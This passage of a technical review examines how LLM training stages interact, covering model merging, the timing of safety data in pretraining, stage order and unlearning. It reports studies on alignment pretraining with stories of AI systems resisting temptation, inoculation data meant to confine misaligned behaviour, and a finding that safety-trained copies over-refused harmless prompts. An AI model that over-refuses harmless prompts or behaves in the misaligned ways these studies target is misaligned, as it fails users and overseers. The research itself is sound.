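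Joint reinforcement learning went much worse. In trials with an 8-billion-parameter model, training on instruction following and function calling together raised the instruction-following score from 0.731 to 0.801 but lowered the function-calling score from 61.2 to 54.5. Adding a reward for general chat restored function calling, but instruction following then fell to 0.687, below its starting score. For the final model, Tsymboi and colleagues trained three copies of the SFT model with reinforcement learning, one per domain, and merged them. The merged model scored 69.6 on the internal chat benchmark, close to the 70.7 of the copy trained only for chat.

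Joint training does worse than merging here, although in theory adding the weight changes approximates joint training. A realistic amount of training may not minimise a combined loss well. The merge also used SLERP, which interpolates between two models at a time along an arc, rather than plain addition. If each merge is half and half, the last model to be merged gets half the weight and the other two get a quarter each, so the order of merging can matter. All three copies started from the same SFT model, so the experiment doesn't test whether the changes from SFT and reinforcement learning would add up if each started from the base model.

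Merging more models tends to expose more problems. In *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse*, Cao, Ran and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned separate copies of Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and T5 models on eight language tasks, then merged the eight copies of each model. With most methods, the merged models typically lost 10 to 25% of the separate copies' accuracy, but the loss varied widely between tasks. With task arithmetic on Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy fell only from 96.0% to 94.4% at judging the sentiment of film reviews, but from 78.9% to 22.5% at working out what pronouns refer to. In another test, which merged 25 random groups of eight Mistral-7B fine-tunes, only one group stayed within 10% of the original performance.

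Cao and colleagues found that whether a merge failed depended far more on the choice of tasks than on the merging method. Measures of conflict between the task vectors, such as the share of weights that two vectors change in opposite directions, barely predicted which merges would fail. Differences between the models' internal representations were much better predictors.

The gap formula helps explain why the weight measures fail. The term H_B g_A depends on how loss B curves along A's change, and two vectors can interfere through this curvature without pointing in opposite directions. In the two-weight example, τ_B is zero, so the vectors can't conflict, but adding them still fails.

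Results are also discouraging for fine-tunes not made for merging. In *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, Hitit and Girrbach (2025) tested six merging methods on twelve existing fine-tunes of each of four open models, using sixteen benchmarks. Many of the fine-tunes had overlapping or conflicting aims. The methods designed to handle interference typically did not notably improve on the base model. Training stages also have overlapping and sometimes conflicting aims, so they may resemble these fine-tunes more than they resemble eight separate image tasks.

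### Does successful addition mean that stages add up?

Suppose a developer takes k full-batch steps on each of two losses, with learning rate η. To first order, adding separate fine-tunes (with α = 1), training jointly and running the stages in either order all move the weights by −kη(g_A + g_B). The second-order terms that involve only one task are the same too. The results differ in the terms that link the tasks:

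| Procedure | Second-order terms linking A and B |
|---|---|
| Add separate fine-tunes | None |
| Train jointly | ½k(k − 1)η²(H_B g_A + H_A g_B) |
| A, then B | k²η² H_B g_A |
| B, then A | k²η² H_A g_B |

When k is large, joint training lies about halfway between the two sequences. Adding the separate weight changes leaves out the terms that link the stages, H_B g_A and H_A g_B, so it matches joint training if the sum of those terms is small. The order of the stages stops mattering if the difference between the terms is small, and either condition can hold without the other.

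In the earlier example, one stage pulls a single weight halfway to 0 and the other pulls it halfway to 1. Run separately from 0.5, the stages change the weight by −0.25 and +0.25. These changes add up to zero, so the merged model stays at 0.5, the joint optimum, where the sum of the two squared-distance losses is lowest. When the same stages run in sequence, however, the result depends on their order.

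Exact cancellation like this would be a coincidence for most pairs of tasks, so the success of addition across many tasks is decent evidence that first-order effects dominate in short fine-tunes. It's weaker evidence about long stages, because doubling the number of steps doubles the first-order change but roughly quadruples the linking terms. Models can also get similar benchmark scores even when their weights differ considerably.

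The need for scaling factors below 1 also suggests a limit on adding weight changes. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues report that the best value is typically below 1, and Morrison and colleagues found the same for the skill vectors they added to their assistant. If each task vector affected only its own task, there would usually be no reason to shrink it, since α = 1 would give every task the full benefit of its fine-tune. Some shrinking may only correct for overlap, however. If two fine-tunes each move a weight from 0 to a shared target of 1, adding their changes gives 2, and α = ½ brings the weight back to 1. Running the same stages in sequence would have stopped at 1 in either order.

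Adding the weight changes must give the same result as sequential training if the model's outputs are linear in its weights and its task vectors are fully disentangled. Training on task A then doesn't change the outputs on task B's inputs, so the gradient of B is the same as at the base, and the B stage changes the weights as it would have alone. But post-training stages often share inputs. SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning may all use similar prompts, and the later stages are meant to change the model's responses to them, so the definition of disentanglement doesn't fit these stages.

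Morrison and colleagues also came close to testing this directly. They measured the weight change from training on a skill after the general stage, added scaled versions of it to the assistant, and compared the results with those from the weight change learned by training the base model on that skill. If the stages added up, the two weight changes would be identical. Instead, the one learned after the general stage damaged general skills much more, whether the skill was science, coding or safety. They suspect this happens because the skill data differs from the general data. When they mixed an equal amount of general data into the later science stage, the model lost much less general skill and also did better at science.

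## Does it matter whether safety data is mixed in or added afterwards?

Yes, at least in small models, though most experiments that move safety data also change how much of it the model sees. If training were equivalent to minimizing one weighted sum of losses, with each dataset's weight depending only on how much of it the model saw, moving the same safety data from post-training into pretraining would make little difference. In the few experiments that hold the amount fixed, the timing does matter. Safety data added late often has a stronger immediate effect, but the effect of early data tends to persist better through further training.

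### Feedback during pretraining

The usual recipe is to pretrain on web text, which includes insults and falsehoods, and then train the model not to repeat them. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, tried giving feedback during pretraining instead. They trained copies of the smallest GPT-2 (124 million parameters) on 3.3 billion tokens each. An automatic scorer checked each sentence or line for offensive language, personal information such as email addresses, or violations of the standard Python style guide. The best method overall put a "good" or "bad" marker before each segment. The model learned to predict both kinds of text, and at test time the researchers started its output with the "good" marker. The average toxicity score of its text fell from 0.0141 to 0.0011.

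For comparison, the researchers took ordinary models 50% or 90% of the way through pretraining and used feedback for the rest. On personal information, where lower scores are better, feedback throughout scored 0.0013, feedback in the last half 0.0018, and feedback in the last tenth 0.0023. The gap remained after they retuned the learning rate for the late runs.

All these models trained on about the same amount of text, but the ones given feedback late had it on only half or a tenth of that text. Korbak and colleagues link the result to the quantity of feedback. The result is therefore as good evidence that more feedback helps as that earlier feedback helps.

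In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to a 1.7-billion-parameter model and to harmful content in general. They rewrote harmful web pages to explain the harm, turned the worst ones into refusals and moral lessons, and scattered a warning tag through text that a classifier had flagged as unsafe. Their text-generation method, SafeBeam, uses the tag to avoid unsafe responses. It extends several candidate responses at once and, at each step, drops the half for which the model gives the tag the highest probability.

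After SFT that included refusals, models with and without safety pretraining both complied with almost no harmful requests. They differed after a further short fine-tune on harmless school mathematics problems. The ordinary model then complied with 38.8% of harmful requests, and the model with the full safety pretraining with 8.4%. Removing the harmful pages without the other safety measures raised compliance to 43.8%, perhaps because the model had never been trained on the material it was supposed to refuse.

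Maini and colleagues also compared a model trained with the warning tag from pretraining onwards with one that had the tag only in SFT. After the mathematics fine-tune, compliance was about 8% for the first model and about 30% for the second. But the first model was trained on tagged text in both stages, and on far more of it, so this comparison also changed both timing and amount.

### When should safety data start?

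In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) varied when they added the same kinds of safety data. They pretrained four 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens each. For three of them, they added the safety data after 0%, 20% or 60% of those tokens and used only text rated safe until then. The fourth, the "100%" case, was trained only on text rated safe, without the safety data. The table shows which start gave the fewest harmful responses.

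| When tested | Ordinary sampling | SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After SFT | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After a further fine-tune on school mathematics | 20% | 0% |

With ordinary sampling, the 100% model was the least safe after pretraining, which fits what Maini and colleagues found about filtering.

Sam and colleagues suggest that a model needs a general grasp of language before safety data can teach it more than shallow rules. SafeBeam relies on a strong link between the tag and harmful text, and adding safety data from the start (0%) gives the model the most time to learn that link. In line with this, a simple classifier using the model's internal activations separated safe from unsafe text best when safety data was included from the start. But in a harder adversarial test, starting at 20% or 60% worked better than starting at 0%, even with SafeBeam.

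However, a later start also means less safety data. Starting at 0% of training mixes safety data into all 600 billion tokens, starting at 20% mixes it into the last 480 billion, and starting at 60% mixes it into the last 240 billion. Sam and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that timing must matter as well because safety didn't rise steadily with the amount of safety data.

That reply works only if, with timing fixed, more safety data never makes a model less safe. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) gives a reason to doubt this. It compares nine copies of Nemotron 3 Super, a 120-billion-parameter model, that differed only in how much of one kind of safety data they were trained on in midtraining, from 10 million to 1.8 billion tokens. The data was meant to confine misaligned behaviour to contexts with a special marker. The smallest amount had little effect, but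 beyond that the benefit didn't rise steadily with the amount. One suggested reason is that, past 300 million tokens, the model starts to learn more from the examples of bad behaviour than from the condition attached to them.

If Sam and colleagues' safety data has a similar best amount, the amount alone could explain the whole table. Ordinary sampling would work best with a moderate amount, and SafeBeam with as many tags as possible. The experiment can't rule this out. The error estimates don't help much, because they come from sampling each model five times, not from repeating the pretraining.

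### Holding the amount fixed

Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026), in *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, removed the difference in dose, but with music, instruction and chemistry data instead of safety data. (They cite Sam and colleagues as showing that earlier is better, which fits the SafeBeam results but not the ones with ordinary sampling.) Their models had 135 million or 1 billion parameters and went through three stages:

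1. pretraining on web text, with or without some of the target data mixed in
2. post-training on the target data, such as music
3. fine-tuning on something else, such as chemistry.

The third stage corresponds to the mathematics fine-tune in the safety experiments. Feng and colleagues measured the loss on held-out target data after stage 2 and again after stage 3.

In the fixed-amount test, the target was music and the later fine-tune was chemistry. Each model made one pass over the music data, with 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of it in pretraining and the rest in post-training. As more of the data moved into pretraining, music loss was higher immediately after post-training but lower after the chemistry fine-tune. This held for music datasets of 30, 150 and 300 million tokens.

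Feng and colleagues report that the best split lies between the two extremes. They also report that the loss after the chemistry stage improved consistently as they moved more data early, so an intermediate split makes most sense for a developer who cares about both losses.

A second test let post-training run until the music loss stopped improving. The models ended this stage with nearly the same music loss, whatever share of the music data they had seen in pretraining, but those with more early exposure kept more of their skill after the chemistry stage. Early exposure came on top of post-training here, so the models didn't all see the same amount of music data. Still, the test shows that a score at the end of post-training may be a poor predictor of how much skill survives the next stage.

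Feng and colleagues then tried many learning rates and other settings on four combinations of target and later fine-tune. With the smaller model, mixing improved the trade-off in all four combinations between keeping the target skill and learning the new one. With the larger model, mixing helped when the target was music or a modern mixture of instructions, but made no noticeable difference to this trade-off when the target was FLAN, an older instruction dataset. The mixed models in these experiments also had extra training on the target data.

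A larger model shows a hint of the same effect. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned the public SFT version of OLMo 2 7B on chemistry and measured how much it forgot of 50,000 of its SFT examples. It forgot less about examples that the base model had already predicted well. Among examples that the SFT model predicted equally well, it forgot these familiar ones about a quarter as much as the unfamiliar ones. However, the experiment did not control what the base model had seen, and familiar examples may be easier to retain for other reasons.

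### Why early data might last longer

Feng and colleagues explain the effect with a two-layer linear network. Each feature the network can learn has a strength equal to the product of two weights, uv. If the feature's correct strength is a and its loss is ½(uv − a)², the gradient is (uv − a)v for u and (uv − a)u for v. When both weights are zero, both gradients are zero, so training never changes them.

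The analysis divides the features into three groups. Features in the first group have the same correct strength in every stage. Those in the second also appear in every stage, but their correct strength for the target data differs from that for the web text and the later fine-tune. Those in the third, the specialised features, matter only for the target data.

Pretraining on web text alone leaves the specialised features at zero, and they stay there during post-training. The model can then improve on the target data only by changing the conflicting features, and the later fine-tune changes those again. If a fraction α of the pretraining data is target data, a specialised feature of strength β acts like one of strength αβ. These networks learn strong features first, so they learn this one if αβ is large enough. No inputs in the later fine-tune use the feature, so its gradient is zero and the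 feature remains.

An example with two weights shows the consequence. Suppose the target loss is ½(θ1 + θ2 − 1)², and the later fine-tune moves θ1 to 0 without changing θ2. A model at (1, 0) has a target loss of 0 before the fine-tune and 0.5 after it. A model at (0, 0.8) has a target loss of 0.02 both before and after. The first model is better at the end of post-training but much worse after the fine-tune, the same reversal as in the music experiment.

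The theory is more a plausible sketch than a proof about language models. Unused weights in a real network are rarely exactly zero, so the network could learn specialised features during a long enough post-training stage. The theorem also covers only how much the target loss rises, not its final value. In the idealised case, the model with early exposure never learns the conflicting features, so it could forget nothing and still be worse at the target task.

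The formal assumptions also contradict each other. One requires αβ to exceed the strength of the conflicting features in the mixed data. That strength is at least α times their strength in the target data, so β must exceed the target-data strength. Another assumption requires β to be less than half the target-data strength, so no value of α satisfies both. The second assumption can probably be dropped, since the proof seems to use it only to get a convenient bound.

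Lasting safety may not require early data. In *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026), an ordinary 1.7-billion-parameter model learned from the safety-pretrained model of Maini and colleagues through on-policy distillation, in which the student writes text and the teacher's probabilities guide its training. After the same safety post-training, the student kept more of its safety when fine-tuned on school mathematics than the ordinary model did without distillation, although the student had an extra stage of training. A late stage still gave it some of the durability attributed to early data in the other experiments, so the kind of training probably matters as well as its position.

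### Repeating the data

Training can repeat a small dataset many times, which makes "the same amount" of data harder to define. In *The Finetuner's Fallacy*, Baek, Monti and colleagues (2026) pretrained 1-billion-parameter models on 200 billion tokens. Up to 5% of those tokens came from a specialised dataset of music, chemistry or mathematical proofs, and they then fine-tuned the models on the same dataset. Each dataset had 300 million tokens, so a 5% share meant about 33 passes through it.

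Early mixing lowered the final loss on new specialised text by up to 2.0% for music, 1.5% for proofs and 0.8% for chemistry. On music, an ordinary model needed 1.75 times as much pretraining to reach the same loss. Models trained with early mixing also retained more of their general knowledge during fine-tuning.

The mixed models had far more exposure to the specialised data, but the ordinary models couldn't have caught up by repeating it more in fine-tuning. Baek and colleagues ran each fine-tune for as long as it helped and tuned its learning rate. After about five passes, the loss on new text began to rise because the model was memorising its examples. During pretraining, the surrounding web text delayed memorisation much longer. Adding 10% or 20% web text to the fine-tuning stage slowed the overfitting but didn't close the gap between the ordinary and mixed models.

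The value of another pass over a dataset depends on the data around it, so counting passes doesn't give even a rough estimate of the dataset's weight in the finished model.

Baek and colleagues advise using specialised data as early as possible, but they found an exception for small datasets. With 30 million tokens of music and a long pretraining run, including the data from the start repeated it too many times, and adding it only in the last 20 billion tokens worked better. With 3 million tokens, even the late start led to overfitting. The same may be true of safety data, so a small set of carefully written examples might work better if added late, while a large synthetic corpus could go in from the start.

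### Early and late alignment data

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a fixed-amount test with data about values. The researchers used a language model to write first-person comments on about a tenth of the pretraining documents, judging each document by a written constitution. The comments average 53 tokens and make up about 0.55% of the training data. One 3-billion-parameter model was trained on them throughout 500 billion tokens of pretraining. Another was trained on the same comments only in the cooldown, the last part of pretraining, when the learning rate falls. It processed the annotated documents again as context, but only the comments counted towards its loss in that stage, so both models learned from exactly the same tokens.

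After identical SFT, the early model followed the constitution more closely than the late one, especially on hard questions. It also chose the risky option less often in moral dilemmas of a kind the training had never targeted. The late model did no better on these dilemmas than a model trained without the comments. The gap between early and late was about 4 percentage points for 1.7-billion-parameter models trained on 100 billion tokens and 19 points for the larger ones. But the late model was at least as good at resisting attempts to elicit harmful answers. Minder and colleagues suspect that recent exposure to the comments strengthens the refusals that SFT teaches.

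The benefit also depended on the SFT data, and was much smaller when the SFT responses didn't match the character in the comments. The effect of early data can therefore depend on a much later training stage.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) found a smaller advantage for early data. They wrote synthetic articles and stories in which an AI system faces a temptation and behaves well, and added them to the training data of 6.9-billion-parameter models. They then tested the models with multiple-choice questions about similar situations. An ordinary base model chose the misaligned option 45% of the time, compared with 9% for a base model trained with the synthetic data throughout.

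Tice and colleagues also spread about 5.5 billion synthetic tokens through all of one model's training and gave a second model 500 million in a short extra stage at the end. After identical SFT and DPO, the first model chose the misaligned option 13.2% of the time and the second 15.2%. Before post-training, the late data had the larger effect. If only the amount mattered, the model with eleven times as much data should have done clearly better, unless the benefit levels off well before 5.5 billion tokens. With one training run per condition, the 2-point gap could also be chance.

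These effects may not survive the longer post-training that developers now use. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, describes a test with a model about the size of o4-mini. One copy was trained on 340 million tokens of the aligned stories, another on the same amount of stories about misbehaving AI systems, and a third on neither. All three then went through SFT and reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. On questions close to the stories, the copies still differed in the expected order, though by less than Tice and colleagues had found. In tests where the model acted as an agent, the copies' average scores were about the same. On one test of concern for human wellbeing, the copy trained on the misaligned stories did better than the one trained on the aligned stories.

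The result doesn't contradict Minder and colleagues, whose late model also failed to improve on unfamiliar dilemmas. OpenAI suggests that earlier data might have more lasting effects, but its experiment added the stories only after pretraining. Minder and colleagues tested early data, but followed it only with SFT. So it's still unclear whether values learned early in pretraining survive a long stage of reinforcement learning in a large model.

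### Could a combined loss with different weights explain the results?

Two schedules can use the same number of safety tokens but give them different weights in a combined loss. If the learning rate averages half its peak during the cooldown, data seen then counts, to first order, half as much as the same data seen at the peak. Later training may undo part of an early change, which would instead reduce the weight of the early data. So an early and a late schedule could both minimise a weighted sum of the same losses, with different weights.

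Minder and colleagues' early model did better on values, while their late model did at least as well against attacks. If the two models differed only in the weight of the comments, we might expect one to do better on every test of alignment. But a difference in weight could still produce this result if the best weight for one test is too high or too low for the other. The uneven effect of dose in the Nemotron experiment suggests that this is possible.

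The reversal in the music experiment is harder to explain this way. If moving music data into pretraining only reduced its weight, the loss on music should be higher after post-training, as it was, but one would also expect it to stay higher after an identical chemistry stage. Instead, it ended up lower. This could in principle happen with two models that minimise differently weighted sums, because the chemistry stage may disturb one solution more than the other. But a developer who knew only the weights and the current loss would have wrongly predicted which model would have the lower music loss after the chemistry stage.

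So the fixed-amount experiments are clearer evidence against order-invariance than against every possible combined loss. Even the apparent effect of order could come from learning rate, because pretraining and post-training used different schedules. One experiment tests order more directly by swapping the order of identical safety and web text, rather than moving data between stages that also differ in length and learning rate.

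## Do the same stages in a different order give a different model?

Changing the order of the stages often gives a different model, but the difference may appear only after further training. When researchers tested models straight after the last stage, order mattered a lot in some experiments and very little in others. Two groups tested their models again after another stage, and both found clear effects of training history, even between models that had scored about the same before that stage.

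### All six orders of three stages

Researchers at Meta and the University of Oxford ran the largest of these experiments, described in *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026). They trained models with 2.3 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens each. Half the tokens were text, a quarter were for describing images and a quarter were for generating them. One model trained on all three kinds of data together, and the others trained on one kind at a time, covering all six possible orders.

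On visual tasks, every order gave worse results than joint training, including the orders that began with images, which the researchers tried because people usually learn to see before they learn to talk. Using 12.5% of the training to replay earlier data closed only a small part of the gap.

The jointly trained model did better than the sequential ones on almost every measure. This is evidence against claim 2, that the final model minimises a positive weighted sum of the stage losses. If it did, no other model could beat it on every stage loss at once, because that other model would have a lower sum. But the measures were benchmarks rather than losses, and a sequence that ends with text might still match a joint run that gives text more weight. The researchers also used a single random seed throughout, so small differences between the six orders may be chance.

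To find out why images introduced late have less effect, the researchers took models with 0 to 800 billion tokens of text-only training and trained each on the same further 200 billion tokens, half text and half images. The more text a model had already trained on, the weaker the activity in its layers reserved for images, and the less attention it gave to image tokens. The researchers call this "vision laziness" and suggest that a model with strong language skills can often guess from the text, so it learns less from the images.

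Weak activity doesn't necessarily mean poor performance. Models with a longer text-only phase did worse on most visual tasks, but they had also trained on less image data because the total was fixed at 1 trillion tokens. Still, the activity measurements suggest that a model can learn different things from the same data depending on what it trained on earlier.

### Two experiments where order hardly mattered

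Consistency training teaches a model to treat a misleading version of a prompt, such as one that suggests a wrong answer, as it would treat the plain version. In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) picked the two best methods for each of three models and ran them in both orders. The table shows how far a suggested wrong answer swayed each model on general-knowledge questions, where 0 means no effect.

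| Model | Before training | Best method first | Best method last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.520 | 0.004 | 0.005 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.202 | 0.014 | 0.018 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.378 | 0.034 | 0.071 |

Gautam and colleagues describe the effect of order as marginal and inconsistent. The largest difference is on Qwen, where the last stage alone doesn't explain the result. Used alone, the better method brought the score to about zero and the other brought it to 0.072, but the model that finished with the better method ended at 0.071. Without error estimates, it's hard to tell whether the difference between orders is real.

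There are two reasons to expect the order of the stages to have little effect here. First, the methods have nearly the same aim, and in Gemma 3 4B they shifted internal activations in similar directions (cosines of about 0.75 to 0.79). Losses this similar should usually have a small bracket. Second, most of the methods brought the score close to zero on their own, which left little room for order to change it.

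In the other experiment, the stages mostly trained different weights. Ye, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Synergy over Discrepancy*, trained Llama 2 7B on question answering in one stage and summarisation in another, with separate adapters (small sets of extra weights added to an existing model) for each.

| Schedule | Question answering | Summarisation |
|---|---|---|
| Question answering first | 70.5 | 40.9 |
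| Summarisation first | 70.4 | 40.8 |
| Alternating after each pass through the data | 70.3 | 40.7 |

Ye and colleagues explain that a later stage can't overwrite an earlier stage's adapters. This resembles the earlier example in which each stage adjusts a separate weight, so both orders give the same result, whether or not that result matches joint training. The separation may be incomplete because their algorithm also allows small changes to the shared weights.

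The grouping of datasets into stages mattered more than the order of the stages. When Ye and colleagues randomly split the same four datasets into two stages, the scores fell to 68.1 and 39.0.

### Two rounds of DPO

In theory, the order of DPO stages doesn't matter if each one converges and uses the previous stage's model as its reference policy. Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of sequence on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using LoRA, in *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*. They took two objectives, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, from each of four preference datasets and trained on them in both orders.

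Bhandari and colleagues study how the second stage affects the first objective. With HH-RLHF, a dataset about helpful and harmless responses, training on helpfulness cut the model's earlier gain on harmlessness by 24%. In the reverse order, training on harmlessness cut the earlier gain on helpfulness by 69%. With UltraFeedback, using instruction following and honesty as the objectives, the second stage strengthened the first objective in both orders. They conclude that the effect depends on how the objectives are related and how strong a signal each one gives.

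These figures compare a model before and after its second stage, but to see whether order matters, we need to compare the two final models. The table gives the share of held-out response pairs on which the final model preferred the better response more strongly than the original model did. A score of 50% means no overall change.

| Dataset | Objective | Objective trained first | Objective trained last |
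|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Harmlessness | 61.4% | 59.7% |
| HH-RLHF | Helpfulness | 55.4% | 57.8% |
| HelpSteer2 | Verbosity | 80.1% | 83.9% |
| HelpSteer2 | Coherence | 57.0% | 59.8% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Harmlessness | 95.9% | 95.4% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Helpfulness | 57.4% | 58.7% |
| UltraFeedback | Instruction following | 87.8% | 87.9% |
| UltraFeedback | Honesty | 84.1% | 86.0% |

The final models are much more alike than you would expect from the forgetting figures. Six of the eight scores are higher when their objective is trained last, but the differences are at most 3.8 points. With one random seed and roughly 400 to 1,000 test pairs per objective, several of these differences could be due to chance.

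This is only weak support for the theory, because the stages were short. For HH-RLHF, each stage was a single pass of about 281 steps, which probably wasn't enough to converge. Changing the order of short stages tends to make little difference anyway.

The averages also don't show how much preferences changed on individual pairs. When helpfulness training followed harmlessness training on HH-RLHF, the model's preference strengthened on 47.5% of the harmlessness pairs and weakened on most of the rest. Bhandari and colleagues tracked individual pairs from one stage to the next but didn't compare them between the two orders, so the final models could have similar averages and still disagree about many pairs.

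The second objective didn't seem to directly oppose the first, since the two gradients were almost perpendicular in all eight runs, with cosines between −0.007 and 0.028. To first order, a step perpendicular to a loss's gradient leaves that loss unchanged, so curvature may explain some of the forgetting. However, the measurements used small batches, and noise in a gradient also pushes the cosine towards zero.

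### Similar before DPO, different after it

A test at the end of one stage can miss a difference that affects the next. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, looked for such differences in OLMo 2 1B, a small open model. They took a version that had trained on 49 billion tokens, made six copies, and trained each copy on 500 million more tokens from a different source. The sources were safety text, writing about norms and AI behaviour, mathematics, synthetic educational text, and two collections of web text. The safety text described harmful scenarios and included unsafe draft responses with critiques or revisions.

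All six copies then went through the same SFT, which included examples of refusals, and the same DPO on general preference data. Lu and colleagues measured how often each copy refused harmful requests, averaged over three benchmarks.

| Last 500 million tokens of pretraining | Refusals after SFT | Loss during DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Web text | 89.5% | 32.2 points |
| Safety text | 88.2% | 24.0 points |

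The safety copy began DPO with a slightly lower refusal rate but ended about 7 points higher. DPO changed the weights of both copies by almost exactly the same amount, so the safety copy hadn't simply learned less. A third version, which went straight to SFT without the extra 500 million tokens, lost 37.8 points, so even the web text gave some protection.

The copies were similar but not identical after SFT. None of the other five differed significantly from the safety copy, but with three seeds each, these tests can easily miss a real difference. A test across all six copies was just significant at the 5% level (F = 3.3). A head start can't explain the safety copy's advantage, since it started behind the web copy.

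One possible explanation is that a refusal rate is a coarse measure. Suppose the log-odds that two models refuse a request are 1 and 3. If each model always gives its more probable response, both refuse. If DPO then lowers both log-odds by 2, the first model complies and the second still refuses. The models already differed before DPO, but a count of refusals didn't show it. Lu and colleagues did not establish whether this happened. They looked for a difference along a direction in the models' activations associated with refusal, but that direction didn't clearly separate the two copies.

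The content of the last 500 million tokens also mattered. Mathematics and the second web collection gave no protection, and the writing about norms gave mixed results. Synthetic educational text helped on some benchmarks, and after DPO the copy trained on it was statistically indistinguishable from the safety copy. The writing about norms contained more explicit refusal phrases than the safety text did, so the protection probably doesn't come from imitating those phrases.

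### Swapping the last two blocks of text

The main comparison tests the effect of data, not order, because only one of the two copies had trained on the safety text. To test order, Lu and colleagues trained two more copies, each on 500 million tokens of web text and 500 million tokens of safety text, in opposite orders. SFT and DPO were again the same for both. The table shows how many points of refusal each copy lost during DPO.

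| Benchmark | Safety text first, web text last | Web text first, safety text last |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 12.7 | 2.6 |
| BeaverTails | 44.2 | 25.2 |
| XSTest | 50.7 | 34.8 |
| Average | 35.9 | 20.9 |

The copy that finished on web text lost about as much as the one that had never trained on the safety text. So 500 million tokens of web text seem to have removed nearly all the benefit of the safety text.

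The two blocks had the same length, kind of loss and learning rate, but the evidence has two weaknesses. Lu and colleagues report how far refusal rates fell in this test but not what they were after SFT, so one model may have lost fewer refusals because it had fewer to begin with. They also ran each block of pretraining only once, since their three seeds cover only SFT, DPO and testing. Neither problem seems likely to explain all of a 15-point gap.

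The result counts clearly against claim 3, but less clearly against claim 2, because the two models could minimise different weighted sums of the same losses, with the most recent text weighted more heavily. Reversing the stages had this effect in the earlier example with pulls towards 0 and 1.

Feng and colleagues found a similar hidden effect with music data, but their model retained the earlier data better, perhaps because the music data was mixed into the web text instead of coming before it in one block.

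### How general is the effect?

Lu and colleagues repeated the main comparison with other kinds of later training and with another model, Pythia 1B. In the reinforcement learning tests, a program checked the model's answers to arithmetic problems, and nothing in the reward concerned refusals.

| Later training | Refusal lost, web copy | Refusal lost, safety copy |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on preferences from AI feedback | 32.2 | 24.0 |
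| DPO on preferences from human votes | 9.1 | 6.8 |
| Reinforcement learning on greatest common divisors | 16.9 | 6.1 |
| Reinforcement learning on number puzzles | 18.2 | 10.5 |
| DPO on preferences from AI feedback, Pythia 1B | 25.3 | 10.5 |

The safety copy lost less every time. In reinforcement learning, both copies learned the new task about equally well, reaching 59.4% and 58.7% accuracy on greatest common divisors and about 40% on the puzzles. The Pythia result is harder to interpret because the copies were further apart after SFT, at 84.3% for web text and 79.6% for safety text, but the safety copy still finished about 10 points ahead.

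The lasting effect was a general tendency to refuse rather than better judgement about what to refuse. In the main experiment, the safety copy also refused more harmless or borderline prompts, and a separate classifier found at most a weak difference in how harmful the two copies' outputs were. The safety copy also scored about 0.9 points lower on tests of general capability. The extra refusals of harmless prompts didn't appear on Pythia, where both copies refused about 38% of borderline prompts. Exploratory tests of values and of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) found no stable difference.

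The effect weakened when the last block made up a smaller share of pretraining. The table shows how many more points of refusal the web copy lost than the safety copy. The first figure is slightly larger than in the main comparison because it includes test prompts that overlap with the safety text.

| Tokens before the last block | Last block relative to earlier training | Extra loss for the web copy |
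|---|---|---|
| 49 billion | 1.02% | 9.1 points |
| 504 billion | 0.099% | 3.0 points |
| 4 trillion | 0.0125% | 0.5 points |

The middle figure has a standard deviation of 4.5 points across seeds, so it isn't clearly above zero. Lu and colleagues attribute the decline to the shrinking share. In a second test, they kept the starting point at 49 billion tokens and used smaller blocks. A block of 50 million tokens still had a clear effect, but one of 5 million had almost none.

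Neither test isolates the effect of the share, because the first also changes how well trained the model is and the second also changes the absolute amount of safety text. At 4 trillion tokens, both copies in the first test still refused more than 99% of AdvBench requests after DPO, so there was almost no loss of refusals to prevent on that benchmark.

If the share is what matters, the effect could still be relevant to real pipelines. Olmo 3's midtraining is about 1.7% as long as its pretraining. But midtraining uses a mixture of data, and safety text would usually be a small part of it.

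### Unlearning after different orders

Yu and colleagues prove that unlearning can greatly magnify the effect of training order. Their theorem covers linear models with more weights than data points. Two models train on the same two datasets in opposite orders, and each stage penalizes moving away from the weights it started from. With randomly drawn data, the two orders almost always give different weights, unless every input in one dataset is perpendicular to every input in the other.

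Both models then go through the same unlearning procedure, which takes gradient steps uphill on the loss for the data to be removed. Let H be the Hessian of that loss and Δ the difference between the two models' weights. One uphill step with learning rate η changes the difference to

Δ_new = (I + ηH)Δ

After t steps, the gap along a direction with curvature h has grown by a factor of (1 + ηh)ᵗ. If ηh is 0.1, a gap of 0.01 grows to about 1.17 in 50 steps. Yu and colleagues show that the two models' predictions on new data also diverge exponentially. After enough steps, at most one of them can still match a model retrained from scratch without the removed data.

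The order of the stages matters here only because it creates the initial gap. A gap of the same size and direction from another cause would grow just as fast. The growth also depends on the steps going uphill. Ordinary training on the same loss would multiply the gap by (1 − ηh) at each step, which shrinks it if the learning rate is small enough. Lu and colleagues' later stages were ordinary training, so the theorem doesn't explain why their copies diverged.

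In their language-model experiments, Yu and colleagues trained models in four stages, varied whether a particular stage came first, second, third or last, and then unlearned that stage. They reset the optimiser at the start of each stage, so momentum left over from the previous stage can't explain the results.

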